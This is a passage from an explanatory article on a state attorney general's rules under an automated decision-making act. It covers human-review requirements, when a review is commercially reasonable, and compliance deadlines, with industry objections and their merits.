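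According to Staney, the presumption applies once the decision-maker has seen the score, whether or not she followed it. The employer can now use a decision that went against the score as evidence in its defense. If that is the full rule, the Chamber got rid of the condition it disliked and ended up with a slightly broader presumption.

### What counts as a meaningful human review?

The act requires a trained reviewer who has the authority to change the decision, looks at the available primary evidence and doesn't simply accept the software's output. The August draft added that, where feasible, the reviewer could not be the person who made the original decision or that person's subordinate. Management could not steer or retaliate against the reviewer, and automated decision-making software could not assist in the review. The company had to confirm a request within 10 days, finish the review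 within 45, and give reasons specific to the requester's evidence.

The draft defined a meaningful review as one that "could change the Adverse Outcome". The reviewer's duties depended on what might have gone wrong. In one example, a property manager refuses to renew a tenant's lease because software predicts that she won't pay her rent. The software counted violations of her rental agreement but had no record that an investigation had cleared her of some of them. Running it again would not help, so the reviewer has to consider her new evidence.

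In another example, a store's software denies a shopper a credit card. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly and that the shopper's credit score was below the cutoff, then confirms the denial without reviewing the underlying evidence. Such a review seems hard to reconcile with the act, which tells reviewers to consider primary evidence. It would also do little for a shopper who complained that the cutoff itself was unfair.

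Crenshaw objected that the interim draft was still too prescriptive. He wrote that the act requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision, omitting its requirements on evidence and on not deferring to the software. He had a better case against the conditions the department added, such as a separate reviewer, which a ten-person firm might struggle to provide.

The act leaves open when a review is "commercially reasonable" and therefore required. The August draft listed seven factors, including the harm to the person, whether it could be reversed, the cost of the review and the size of the company. The draft put the burden of proof on the company and presumed that a review was reasonable if the decision was a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need", such as housing.

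A tenant facing the loss of her home would therefore have a strong claim to a review. The 380 applicants the retailer didn't interview would have a weaker one, but the retailer would need specific evidence to refuse them a review and could not just say that reviews were expensive. This partly restored the appeals that labor and consumer groups had given up in the working group.

According to Staney, the adopted rules keep the 10-day and 45-day deadlines and the ban on AI assistance.

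### Time to comply

Lawmakers set the same date for finishing the rules and for starting to comply with the act, which left businesses little time to prepare once the rules were final. The attorney general adopted the rules on November 19, six weeks before that date.

In a cover letter to the interim draft, the department said the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" and use discretion while companies adjusted. Crenshaw replied that such a statement "does not bind future enforcement decisions" and does not define an egregious violation. He asked for at least 12 months between the publication of the final rules and the date their duties take effect, or else a grace period or staggered deadlines. Failing that, he wanted the department to write its promise of restraint into the rules. He also asked it to publish an estimate of what the rules would cost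 businesses.

Weiser could not have granted all of this. He could delay requirements that exist only in his rules, but the legislature set January 1 as the start date for the act's own notices, explanations and reviews. Companies have other protection for now, because the court order in the xAI case prevents him from enforcing the act and many violations will qualify for the 60-day cure period.

Crenshaw was still right that the department's assurance is worth little, particularly because Weiser's term ends in January 2027. His successor, elected in November 2026, will take office within weeks of the act's start date and can set different enforcement priorities and propose changes to the rules. The new attorney general will also have to decide how hard to defend the law against xAI.
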